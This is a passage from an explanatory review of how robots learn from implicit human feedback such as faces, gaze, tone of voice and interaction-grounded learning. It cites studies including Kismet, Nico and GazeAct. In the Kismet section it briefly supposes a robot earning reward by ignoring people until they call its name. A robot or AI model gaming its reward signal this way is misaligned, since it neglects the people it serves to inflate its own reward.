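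If she smiles after four of ten bad actions and one of ten good ones, the combined estimates are (2.5 + 4)/20 = 32.5% and (2.5 + 1)/20 = 17.5%, a ratio of about 1.9. After forty actions of each kind at the same rates, the ratio is about 2.8. It approaches her true ratio of 4 as the labels accumulate, and a few unlucky early labels distort it less than they would in a decoder with no pooled data.

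Real gains can be small, as Santaniello and colleagues found when they calibrated their brain-signal decoders on new people's data.

### People who label their own recordings

People are the best source of labels for what their own reactions meant, but asking them during the task interrupts it. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) instead asked the 40 people whom Shutter had photographed for REACT to label recordings of themselves.

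The participants watched videos of themselves and the robot, and rated each of its actions from 1 to 7 for photographic skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value. Separate ratings are useful because a joke can be entertaining and still ruin the photograph. Half the participants rated all three qualities for one action before moving to the next action. The other half rated one quality for every action before starting again with the next quality. Everyone rated the robot's actions after each photograph in one series of three, and only at the end in another series.

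Rating one action at a time took an average of 279 seconds for three photographs, while rating one quality at a time took 427 seconds. Participants also found it easier to remember what had happened when they labelled after each photograph, rating the difficulty at 2.1 out of 7, compared with 3.2 when they waited until the end. Labelling more often seemed slightly more disruptive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

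Even in the faster order, people spent more than twice as long labelling the interaction as taking part in it. This estimate uses the total length of the recordings, which suggests that three photographs took about two minutes. The two series together produced only 24 labelled actions per person, which is few for training a decoder from scratch.

The labels were fairly consistent. For each photograph, the sum of a person's ratings for the individual actions correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with their overall rating in a survey. But the sum weights all four actions equally, and the researchers noticed cases where actions just before the photograph mattered more.

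Zhang and colleagues then trained pooled decoders to predict the ratings and tested them on one left-out person at a time. For photographic skill, the average error was 1.16 points, significantly less than the error from always guessing the average rating. For social appropriateness and entertainment, the decoders were not significantly better than that guess.

The result for photographic skill doesn't show how much the decoder learned from faces, because the decoder's input also included the type of action the robot had just taken, which none of the guessing methods used. Turning the camera away from someone's face makes a portrait worse for any sitter, so a program could predict some of the ratings from the action alone. Zhang and colleagues expect that adjusting the decoder to each user would improve it, but they left this for future work.

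### Learning the task and the signals together

A robot may be able to learn what a person's reactions mean without labelled examples, if it knows which tasks she might have in mind. In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) give the robot a list of candidate tasks. For each task, the robot works out which of its past actions would have been correct and labels the person's signals accordingly. If the task is the right one, the signals labelled "correct" should resemble one another and differ from those labelled "wrong".

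One of their examples is a world shaped like a T, where the person wants the robot to go to the left end of the crossbar. The robot knows only that the goal is one of the two ends. Suppose that she looks blank when the robot does well and grins when it makes a mistake, and that the robot knows neither habit:

| Robot's move | Her reaction | Label if the goal is left | Label if the goal is right |
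|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the crossbar | Blank | Correct | Wrong |
| Right along the crossbar | Grin | Wrong | Correct |
| Up the trunk | Blank | Correct | Correct |
| Down the trunk | Grin | Wrong | Wrong |

If the goal is on the left, both of the teacher's grins follow wrong moves, whereas if it is on the right, one follows a wrong move and the other a correct one. A goal on the left gives the grins a consistent meaning, so the robot learns both that the goal is there and that this teacher grins when it makes a wrong move.

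The robot needs to move both along the trunk and left and right. If it has moved only left and right, the two possible goals give opposite labels that are equally consistent. It can learn what a grin means from moves in the trunk, because those are correct or wrong whichever end the person wants, but it can't learn from them which end that is.

Real signals are noisy, so Grizou and colleagues score how well each task separates them. For a candidate task ξ, the program leaves out one signal eᵢ, fits a model θ₋ᵢ to the other signals and their labels, and calculates how probable the left-out signal is given the robot's state sᵢ and action aᵢ. It does this for every signal and multiplies the results:

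P(data | ξ) ≈ p(e₁ | s₁, a₁, ξ, θ₋₁) × p(e₂ | s₂, a₂, ξ, θ₋₂) × …

Leaving out each signal in turn keeps a task from scoring well just because the model has memorised its labels. The robot compares the tasks in pairs and accepts one when its score is more than 90% of the pair's total in every comparison. Until then, it seeks out states and actions where the candidate tasks' predictions conflict. In simulations, a robot that only pursued the most likely task rarely gathered enough evidence to identify the right one.

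Grizou and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible goals, using recordings of brain signals from people who had watched a device move towards or away from a target. One run used recordings that an ordinary classifier could decode with 80% accuracy. The robot identified its first task after about 85 steps, when a conventional decoder would still have been partway through a 400-step calibration.

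The new method was right about every first task it identified from the brain recordings. Conventionally calibrated decoders got 73% to 76% of first tasks right even with the cleanest recordings. But those decoders stopped learning after calibration, so a version that kept updating might have narrowed the gap.

The method couldn't settle on a task within 500 steps when a classifier could read the artificial signals only 50% to 60% of the time. Faces may often be that hard to read. For example, Parreira and colleagues' networks for anticipating failures did little better than chance on new people, although a model fitted to one person might do better.

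Recorded signals also can't change in response to the robot, whereas a person who thinks the robot has misunderstood her may start exaggerating her signals. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues tested a related method live with eight people, who had usable control from the start without calibration (*Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, 2015). This is encouraging, but the experiment used brain signals, and the people were there to assess the device.

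### Two shelves and two explanations

The tie between left and right in the T can happen in an ordinary task. Suppose a robot puts mugs and glasses on a top or bottom shelf, and its owner either smiles or frowns:

| Object | Shelf | Reaction | If she smiles when pleased | If she smiles at mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Top | Smile | Good | Bad |
| Mug | Bottom | Frown | Bad | Good |
| Glass | Top | Frown | Bad | Good |
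| Glass | Bottom | Smile | Good | Bad |

Suppose a robot is learning from one person's smiles and frowns whether mugs or glasses go on the top shelf. She may want mugs on top and smile when she is pleased, or she may want glasses on top and smile at mistakes. Both explanations fit all her reactions, however many the robot observes. It can learn that smiles and frowns have opposite meanings, but not which one means approval. If it guesses wrong, it will put every object on the wrong shelf.

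Knowing how most people react gives the robot only a starting estimate. If four people in five smile when they are pleased, the robot can start with an 80% belief in the first explanation, that she smiles when pleased. Both explanations predict the same reactions in these four cases, so seeing more of them will not change that belief. The robot needs other evidence, such as a button press or her reaction to something she would certainly dislike, like a broken mug.

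### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that breaks the tie without a list of candidate tasks. The robot observes a context x (such as a mug), takes an action a and receives feedback y (such as measurements of a face), but it never observes the reward r, which is 0 or 1. It has to learn a decoder ψ and a policy π together.

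Xie and colleagues prove that this is possible under three assumptions. First, the feedback must contain information about the reward. Second, for a given reward, the feedback can't depend on the context or the action, so the person has to react to a misplaced mug as she would to a misplaced glass. Third, random actions must usually be bad.

The robot looks for the policy and decoder that together give the largest improvement over a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. Under the second assumption, the improvement that the decoder reports equals:

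[V(π) − V(π_bad)] × Δψ

V is the share of actions that really earn a reward. Δψ is the decoder's average output for good actions minus its average output for bad ones, so it is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, a policy that is always wrong also appears to be an improvement when paired with a reversed decoder.

If one action is good in each context, the two solutions compare as follows:

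| Available actions | Random choices that are good | Score of the correct solution | Score of the reversed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When a robot places objects at random on three shelves, it is wrong two times out of three, so the person's less frequent reaction must be approval. The robot can infer this without being told in advance whether she smiles or frowns when she is pleased. With only two shelves, the scores are tied, so frequency doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval.

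The same rule could fail badly in a home where most actions are acceptable. If 80% of random actions are good, the correct solution scores 0.2 and the reversed one scores 0.8, so the robot would treat the occasional frown as approval and try to provoke more. A later version of the method, in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), allows the reference policy to be either clearly bad or clearly good, provided the designer knows which. That would fix this example, but only because a person would have told the robot that random actions are usually good.

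Sorting a person's reactions into groups by appearance wouldn't be enough to identify approval. The clearest division in her recordings might be between talking and silence, and neither has to mean approval. Xie, Langford and colleagues prove that any method that groups feedback without using the actions fails on some problems that their own method can solve.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits in place of human reactions. The program guessed which digit an image showed, then received a picture of a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong. The program wasn't told what these pictures meant. After 60,000 examples it classified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a program that received the actual rewards.

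The assumption that feedback doesn't depend on the action is unrealistic for faces. Someone watching a robot reach for the top shelf looks up, whether or not she wants the mug there. Xie, Saran and colleagues drop this assumption and train a separate decoder for each action, so that an upward look can't be confused with approval. For each action, the program then has to determine which reaction means approval, and it needs a suitable reference policy.

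The test compared the new method with the earlier one on simulated brain scans of a person who thinks of one of three numbers, sees the program's guess and judges whether it matches. The earlier method was right about 33% of the time, which is chance. The new one was right 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise. Facial reactions to a robot are probably much noisier than that.

Even the newer method assumes that, for a given action and reward, a person's reaction doesn't depend on the context. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) learn separate reward functions for different users of recommender systems instead of using one fixed formula, because the same implicit signal can indicate satisfaction in one case and active dislike in another. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized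 Reward* (2024) gives what it describes as the first provable guarantees for feedback that depends on the context.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to multi-step tasks and reports that its decoder accurately recovered the true rewards in synthetic and real-world data. The method covers tasks where the reward comes only at the end and leaves feedback during the task for future work, but a person watching a robot usually reacts while it is still working.

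## What a teacher's gaze tells a robot

People look where a robot is reaching whether or not they approve, so a glance at a shelf carries little information about reward. But it shows that the shelf matters, and if a person looks there before the robot moves, it also shows what she expects to happen next. Most research on teachers' gaze therefore uses it to identify the relevant object or the next step rather than to estimate reward.

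The eyes alternate between fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot for roughly a tenth to half a second, and fast jumps called saccades. Researchers mostly count fixations, because that is when people take in visual detail. In everyday tasks such as making tea, people look almost entirely at the objects they are using, and their eyes usually reach an object before their hands do.

### Pouring pasta in front of a robot

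Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, studied whether people look at things in the same way when they teach a robot. Twenty people, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before, wore eye-tracking glasses, and each taught in two ways. In a video demonstration, the teacher did the task with their own hands in front of the robot's camera. In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher guided the robot's arm through the task by hand and chose keyframes, the points at which the robot recorded its joint positions.

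One task was to pour pasta from two cups into two bowls. The other was to put a ladle on the table, and the instruction was either "to the left of the red plate" or "to the right of the yellow bowl". Both instructions described the same gap between the plate and the bowl, so a robot that recorded only the movement couldn't infer which object the teacher was using as the reference.

Teachers rarely looked at anything irrelevant to the task. In video demonstrations of pouring, experts fixated on the object of each action, such as the green cup while reaching for it, at least 75% of the time, and novices did so at least 70% of the time.

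Kinesthetic teaching produced messier gaze data because people kept glancing at the gripper. The kinesthetic recordings contained 12 times as many gaze switches between objects as the video demonstrations, but they were also more than four times as long. On average, novices looked at the gripper more than experts did, probably because they found the arm hard to move, but the difference was not statistically significant.

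Some keyframes mark the boundary between two steps, such as grasping a cup and carrying it. Others fall within a step, as when a teacher records several angles of the same pour. Saran and colleagues compared the object that the teacher looked at most in the three seconds before each keyframe with the one she looked at most in the three seconds after it. The last column is calculated from their figures:

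| Teachers | Object changed at a step boundary | Object changed within a step | Likelihood ratio for a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 24.5% | 19.4% | 1.3 |
| Experts | 27.9% | 15.8% | 1.8 |

A shift in the teacher's gaze from one object to another is therefore weak evidence that a new step has begun. It may be stronger evidence when the person controls the robot remotely. In *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*, Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) used gaze shifts to divide remotely controlled demonstrations into subtasks, and reported that the method divided all the demonstrations of a task consistently.

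The result was clearer in the ladle task, where people looked longer at whichever object their instruction mentioned, even though the ladle ended up in the same place either way. The difference was significant in video demonstrations and when novices guided the robot's arm (kinesthetic teaching), but not when experts did.

### From looking time to a reward function

Saran and colleagues built two algorithms to test whether these patterns could help a robot learn. One labels each frame of a demonstration with a subtask, such as "grasp" or "pour". They added the coordinates of the teacher's gaze just before the last layer of two existing neural networks for recognising activities.

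They report an improvement of up to 6%. That figure comes from the video demonstrations, where one network's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. The other network, which already scored 87.0% on the same videos, gained less than one percentage point. On kinesthetic demonstrations, both networks gained about one point, to reach 63% or 64%.

The other algorithm infers a reward function from the ladle demonstrations. It extends Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates how well each possible reward function R explains a demonstration D, by adding the teacher's gaze G:

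P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

P(D | R) is high if someone who wanted to maximise R would probably have done what the teacher did. Each reward function gives a score to every spot on the table, based on weights for being on or near each object. Putting the ladle between the plate and the bowl fits a function that favours the plate's left side as well as one that favours the bowl's right side. Gaze helps to choose between them:

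P(R | G) = −Σ Iᵢⱼ × fᵢ / fⱼ

Here fᵢ is the time the teacher spent looking at object i. Iᵢⱼ is 1 if she looked longer at object i than at object j but R gives object i less weight, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every pair of objects.

If she looks at the bowl for six seconds and the plate for two, a reward function that gives the bowl more weight matches her gaze and scores 0. One that gives the plate more weight scores −6/2 = −3. The formula never gives a positive number, so it can't be a literal probability. It is presumably a penalty on the logarithm of the probability, in which case a score of −3 makes the reward function that favors the plate about 20 times less likely.

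The penalty is crude when looking times differ only slightly. If the teacher looks at the bowl for 4.1 seconds and the plate for 4, the penalty for favouring the plate is still slightly more than 1, which makes favouring it almost three times less likely, even though a difference of a tenth of a second could easily be chance.

Saran and colleagues tested the inferred reward functions in 100 simulated layouts with the plate and bowl in new positions. They measured policy loss, which is how much less reward the robot's policy earns than the best possible policy, according to the correct reward function. These are the losses after five demonstrations:

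| Demonstrations | Correct object | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
| Video | Plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Kinesthetic | Bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
| Kinesthetic | Plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |

The reported improvement of up to 67% is the average of the two relative reductions for video, 93% for the bowl and 42% for the plate. It doesn't mean the robot succeeded 67% more often. Without gaze, the algorithm did well when the plate was the correct object and badly when the bowl was, as you would expect if it always resolved the ambiguity the same way. Adding gaze helped mostly when the bowl was correct.

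Looking time can show which object the reward depends on, but not whether the ladle should be close to it. A teacher might keep glancing at a vase because she is trying not to knock it over. Taken literally, the formula would then favour reward functions that put the ladle near the vase.

### Looking up to check on the learner

Teachers also look at the person they are teaching. In *Mental Synchronization in Human Task Demonstration*, Oppenheim, Huang and colleagues (2021) analysed nine pairs of people who taught each other to build structures from pipes and Lego. Instructors looked up at the learner 677 times, about four times a minute. In three quarters of cases, they were adding information or highlighting part of the task. One instructor said she looked up "if I felt like I wasn't explaining something very well".

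Oppenheim and colleagues suggest that a robot could use these looks to work out which parts of a demonstration are important and when to ask a question. They caution that people may not check on a robot the same way.

Their data also include only 16 looks during feedback, when the instructor was confirming, clarifying or correcting something. These looks lasted 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds while the instructor was presenting the task, but looking time did not differ significantly between phases of teaching (p = 0.066). Even a real difference wouldn't help a robot tell praise from criticism, because the feedback category includes both confirmations and corrections.

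Studies of robot errors offer only indirect evidence that people's gaze shows how they judge a robot's actions. The coffee robot's customers sometimes looked away during its errors, but they often looked away at other times too. The people who built tables from pipes tended to check their instructions before reacting, so a glance at the instructions might be a sign of doubt, but it might also mean that the person wanted to know what came next.

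None of these experiments tested whether gaze alone can distinguish good robot actions from bad ones. Gaze is probably more useful as feedback when combined with another cue. It helps filter out irrelevant reactions and can narrow down what a relevant one refers to. If someone frowns while looking at the olives the robot has just scattered, the robot has a reason to connect the frown to the olives and not the oven door.

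### How gaze changes with practice

The relationship between one person's gaze and a task may change after a robot learns it. In one experiment, 28 university students guided the arm of Pepper, a humanoid robot, through four cleaning tasks in each of five sessions. The students had no training, the experimenter watched from another room, and Pepper only appeared to learn.

The share of the students' fixations that landed on the robot's hand fell by about 1.5 percentage points from one session to the next. Within a session, it fell by about 4.4 points from one task to the next. The tasks always came in the same order, so some of that drop may be due to differences between the tasks. The average success of the demonstrations rose from 79% in the first session to 91% in the last.

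Once the researchers accounted for practice and other factors, demonstrations with more fixations on the robot's hand were more successful, so looking at the hand is not necessarily a sign of bad teaching. Beginners may look at the hand because they are struggling, while careful teachers may look at it to check whether the sponge is touching the table. The researchers tracked fixations on the hand but not on the rest of the arm, so it is unclear what people looked at instead as they gained experience.

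### Gaze as an extra training signal

A robot can also learn by imitation, copying demonstrations without estimating a reward. In behavioural cloning, a simple form of imitation, a neural network learns to predict from an image what the demonstrator did next. The network may rely on the wrong part of the image, such as something in the background that happened to be there whenever the demonstrator turned left. The demonstrator's gaze is a clue to which part matters.

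Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, included this hint in the training loss:

L = −(1 − α) log π(a | s) + α Σ g log(g / f)

The first term is small if the network gives the demonstrator's action a high probability. In the second term, the sum covers every patch of the image, g is the share of the person's gaze on that patch, and f is the share of the network's activation there. The number α sets how much weight gaze gets. The network needs gaze data only during training, so nobody has to wear an eye tracker when it acts on its own.

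Suppose a person divides her gaze equally between two of four patches. A network that spreads its activation evenly over all four has a gaze loss of 0.69. If it puts 0.4 of its activation on each of her two patches, the loss falls to 0.22. If it puts 0.9 on one of them and only 0.05 on the other, the loss rises to 0.86, because a place where she looked has almost no activation.

Saran, Zhang and colleagues chose this formula because people also use information they aren't looking at. For example, the researchers found that a skilled artificial player of the video game Breakout paid attention to more of the screen than people looked at. The formula therefore doesn't directly penalize activation elsewhere, but the shares have to add up to 1, so activation elsewhere leaves less for the patches the person looked at.

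They tested the method on 20 Atari games, using recordings of human players and a model that predicts where such players look:

| Learning method | Demonstrations | Average improvement with gaze | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 15 minutes | 95% | 19 of 20 |
| Cloning without a record of the player's actions | 300 minutes | 344% | 12 of 20 |
| Inferring a reward function from ranked demonstrations | 30 minutes | 390% | 15 of 20 |

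The smallest average is the most convincing because almost every game improved. Centipede alone contributed a large part of the 344% average, and the 390% average has a standard error of about 204 percentage points.

Gaze also helped the network ignore a misleading shortcut. When the researchers printed the player's previous action on the screen, ordinary behavioural cloning scored 48% lower on average, while the version with gaze scored 34% lower.

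### Gaze-guided robot arms

Researchers have since tried similar methods on robot arms. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people controlling a two-armed robot remotely while watching its camera images on a screen fitted with an eye tracker. They collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, then trained a vision-language-action model with and without a gaze loss and ran each version 100 times on each of 18 tasks.

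Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. In half of the trials, the researchers changed the scene, for instance by moving a cup or adding unfamiliar objects. Success rose in those trials too, from 40.3% to 50.3%.

The weight on the gaze loss has to be small. Pani and colleagues compared several weights and several substitutes for real gaze on six of the tasks:

| Training target for attention | Weight | Average success |
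|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.5% |
| Real gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Real gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Real gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze predicted by software | Not stated | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | Not stated | 55.5% |
| Whole image equally | Not stated | 49.5% |

Predicted gaze, which needs no eye tracker, achieved a little over half of the improvement from real gaze. The main results use the scores for real gaze at the best weight. If the researchers chose that weight because it did best on these six tasks, the 14-point gain on them is probably somewhat too high. The gain averaged about 9 points on the other twelve tasks.

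Gaze can also reduce the computation a robot needs. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded gaze through a virtual-reality headset and trained a robot to predict where a person would look. The robot then processed that part of the image in fine detail and the rest coarsely, much as the human eye does. It needed 20 image patches instead of 324, which cut the computation for vision by 94%. Training was seven times as fast, and distracting objects misled the robot less easily. It also succeeded more often on some precision tasks.

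Both methods use recorded gaze to train the robot. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a system that also tracks the user's gaze while the robot is working, so the user can guide it continuously by looking.

### When gaze makes a robot worse

The equipment people use to demonstrate a task can change where they look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) had people put cutlery in a cup or on a knife rest using their bare hands or one of several devices. When people moved one robot arm to control another at a distance, they looked more at the gripper and less at the cutlery and the cup.

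Ishida and colleagues then used gaze data from each device to train a robot to put a fork in a cup. The demonstrated movements were the same in every case. Only the gaze data differed, and it determined which part of each training image stayed clear while a distracting pattern covered the rest. Each figure is the success rate over 16 trials:

| Source of gaze data | Pick up fork | Place fork | Pick up, with distracting objects | Place, with distracting objects |
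|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| Bare hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Handheld gripper | 75% | 31% | 75% | 19% |
| Robot arm moved by hand | 38% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| One arm controlling another | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

Gaze recorded during bare-handed demonstrations helped in every test, while gaze recorded during remote control was much worse than using no gaze. One likely reason is that joint sensors already give the robot its gripper's position, so training images that show the gripper clearly but obscure the cup leave out information the robot needs. Ishida and colleagues also suggest that gaze divided between several objects is harder to predict.

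Pani and colleagues used the same kind of remote-control equipment, yet their robot improved. Their operators watched the robot's own camera images, including close-ups from its wrists, instead of watching the robot from a distance. The gaze loss also guided the network's attention only slightly and left the images unchanged. Either difference could explain the better result, and neither experiment tested them separately.

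Asking people to look at the cutlery and the cup moved their gaze towards those objects. But gaze on request is deliberate rather than implicit, and in a comparison of headsets, the instruction increased the participants' workload.

Eye trackers also introduce errors. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues had usable data from only 16 of their 20 participants for each task, and the researchers who worked with Pepper discarded the gaze data from 66 of 560 demonstrations because the glasses had missed too much. A robot relying on its own camera would probably do worse. With OpenFace 2.0, which has an average error of 9 degrees, it could easily mistake a look at a plate for a look at the bowl next to it.

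Pani and colleagues had to work out where a point on one camera image would appear on the others. Their program couldn't do this for 29% of the targets on the right wrist camera and 21% on the left, so for those targets they used the centre of the image as the gaze point. In their comparison, training the robot to attend to the centre was worse than using no gaze.

Even perfect tracking would show only where someone's eyes point. A person can stare at a cup while thinking about dinner, or keep track of a bowl at the edge of her vision. Ishida and colleagues note that a fixation shows where and when someone takes in information, but not what information she is looking for.

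Glances at the robot's face are another source of error, because a program that treated everything a teacher looks at as part of the task would include the face. If people checked on a robot as often and for as long as Oppenheim's instructors checked on learners, they would spend about 3.5 seconds of every minute looking at it. The robot could avoid the error by classifying these glances separately, and it could also respond to them. The human learners responded to 70% of their instructors' checks, most often with a nod or a few words, and took about 0.7 seconds on average. A teacher who gets no response may reasonably think the robot hasn't understood, and repeat a step the robot has already learned.

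## Tone of voice and gestures as feedback

People often talk to a robot while their eyes and hands are busy, and how they say a word can carry information that the word doesn't. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech. A robot can respond to prosody without understanding language, much as babies respond to a parent's tone before they can talk.

### What a prosody decoder measures

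Most prosody decoders measure pitch, energy and timing. Pitch depends on how fast the speaker's vocal folds vibrate, and a decoder typically records its average, its range and whether it rises or falls. Energy is the strength of the sound. Timing covers the length of words and pauses.

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) calculate loudness as the average absolute value of the microphone's readings and energy as the average of their squares. Four readings of 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 have a loudness of 0.2 and an energy of 0.04. A burst of 0.8 followed by three zeros has the same loudness but four times the energy, so energy is more sensitive to short, loud sounds such as a sharp "No!"

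A loud voice indicates that someone is worked up, but it isn't enough to identify approval. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) explain in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* that fear, anger and joy all make speech faster, louder and higher in pitch, while sadness and boredom make it slower, quieter and lower.

How pitch changes over time is more useful, at least in speech to babies. Breazeal and Aryananda drew on research by the psychologist Anne Fernald and others, who compared how mothers talk to babies in several languages. In praise such as "Good girl!", the pitch rises and then falls in an exaggerated curve. Prohibitions such as "Don't do that!" are low, loud and choppy. Mothers tend to use rising pitch to get a baby's attention and falling pitch to soothe it. Fernald suggests that these patterns affect babies' emotions directly, for example by relaxing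 them or making them more alert.

### Praising and scolding Kismet

Kismet was a robot head at MIT with movable ears, eyebrows and lips. Breazeal and Aryananda made it look infant-like partly so that people would use baby talk, which is easier to decode than ordinary adult speech. They ignored the words and trained a decoder on 726 recordings of two women who often interacted with the robot.

The decoder first uses energy to separate quiet speech, which is either soothing or neutral, from loud speech. It then uses average pitch to separate loud prohibitions, which are low, from approval and calls for attention, which are high. The last stage uses the rise and fall of praise to tell approval from a call for attention. That stage was right only about 70% of the time during development, compared with more than 90% for the stage that picks out prohibitions.

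On 371 new recordings of the same two women, the full decoder was right 82% of the time. Breazeal and Aryananda then asked five other women, each speaking a different language, to express the same intentions to Kismet. An observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message:

| Intention | Familiar speakers | New speakers, strong | New speakers, medium | New speakers, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
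| Approval | 64 of 84 | 14 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 14 |
| Attention | 55 of 77 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 24 | 7 of 16 |
| Prohibition | 78 of 80 | 20 of 23 | 12 of 36 | 6 of 20 |
| Comfort | 55 of 68 | 16 of 26 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The decoder never mistook approval for prohibition or the reverse, even with new speakers. A robot that scored approval as +1, prohibition as −1 and everything else as 0 would miss a lot of feedback but would not reverse its sign.

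Calls for attention would cause more trouble. The decoder classified 27 of the new speakers' 60 calls as approval, often because the speakers said "Kismet" with a rise and fall in pitch. A robot that learned from this decoder could earn reward by ignoring people until they called its name.

The speech was also closer to explicit feedback than to spontaneous reaction, because the researchers told the women what to express and the women repeated themselves until Kismet's face or posture changed. When the robot didn't smile at praise, one of them raised her pitch. Several said they felt "terrible" or "guilty" when their scolding made the robot look sad. A visible response helps people make themselves understood, but a robot that looks too sad might discourage people from giving the criticism it needs.

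### Learning to wave from tone of voice

Kismet used the decoder's output to change its emotional state, not to learn a task. Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, used tone of voice to teach a task to a humanoid robot called Nico. Nico had to learn which of nine waves its tutor preferred. The waves differed in how far and how fast its elbow moved.

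The decoder compared 15 prosodic features of each utterance with stored examples of the tutor's speech, then classified the utterance as approval or disapproval by a majority vote of the three most similar examples. Nico learned from these classifications by Q-learning. Standard Q-learning differs from the Sarsa rule in the Spanish tutor only by using max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it.

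The learning rate α determines how much a misheard verdict changes the robot's estimate of a wave's value. Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and ignore the value of later waves. If α is 0.5, two approvals raise the wave's value from 0 to 0.75, but a third approval misheard as disapproval drops it to about −0.13. If α is 0.1, the value rises to 0.19 and then falls to 0.07, so it stays positive. A smaller α makes the robot less easily misled, but it also makes the robot learn more slowly.

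Nico learned the desired wave over a series of trials, which shows that tone alone can provide a usable reward. However, Kim and Scassellati demonstrated this with only one speaker, and they had trained the decoder on that speaker's voice.

### Speaking before the robot has finished

In Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008), *How people talk when teaching a robot*, people talked freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They didn't wait for it to finish, whereas Nico's tutor judged each wave once it was complete. The researchers divide what people said into direction, before the robot acts; guidance, while it shows what it is about to do; and feedback, after it has acted.

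This affects credit assignment. Suppose the robot dinosaur turns its head towards the wrong building and the teacher says "no". If the robot counts the head turn as an action, it can correctly apply the "no" to that turn. If it counts only knocking down a building, it will apply the "no" to the last building it knocked down, which may have been the right one.

People also used intense emotional tones without prompting, and they varied what they said and how they said it according to the robot's past performance. Kim and colleagues point out that this variation contradicts a common assumption in reinforcement learning, that the same action always earns the same reward. Praise can fade with repetition, as can groans at repeated mistakes, so a decoder that scored warmth might give the fifth correct choice less reward than the first.

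### Teachers who go quiet when things go wrong

Tone may be less informative when people teach by demonstrating a task. In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) studied 18 students who showed a robot arm how to open a box and cut a wooden banana. Each student guided the arm by hand in some demonstrations and did the task themselves in others. The researchers asked half the students to narrate and told the rest only that the robot could watch and listen.

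When narrators guided the robot's arm, they spoke for 57% of the time during errors, such as dropping an object, and 70% of the time otherwise. Their average loudness was also about a third lower during errors. Saran and colleagues had expected teachers to be more expressive during errors, but moving the arm was difficult, so the narrators may have stopped talking to concentrate on it.

Annotators heard some surprise, laughter and frustration during errors, but all the frustration came from people who had been asked to narrate. The annotators heard none from people who hadn't been asked, even though they also made many errors. A robot that relied on a frustrated tone of voice for feedback would have learned nothing from this second group.

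Saran and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect errors from a second of sound and video at a time. It did better than chance with acoustic features, and adding video helped. However, the researchers split the recordings at random, so the same people were probably in both the training and test data. The best acoustic inputs also included the annotators' emotion labels, which a robot wouldn't have. The errors were mostly the teacher's, so detecting them is not the same as detecting what someone thinks of a robot's choices.

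### Does a louder "no" mean a worse mistake?

If a robot can recognise "yes" and "no", tone helps only if it adds information, such as how good or bad an action was. Knierim and colleagues tested this by limiting teachers to those two words. Fourteen people taught an agent on a grid to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting bombs. They believed the agent was listening to their voice, but it was steered by a second participant, who could hear the teacher and didn't know the task. In pilot tests with an agent that followed a fixed path, teachers had used less expressive voices.

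For 13 of the 14 teachers, "yes" and "no" differed significantly in loudness, and "no" was generally louder. Pitch differed for only seven. Loudness could therefore help a robot that can't make out the words, but these results don't show that loudness reflects the size of a mistake.

To test that, the researchers compared the voices with each action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from state s, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. If the best move leads to a total of 10 and the agent's move leads to 7, the advantage is −3.

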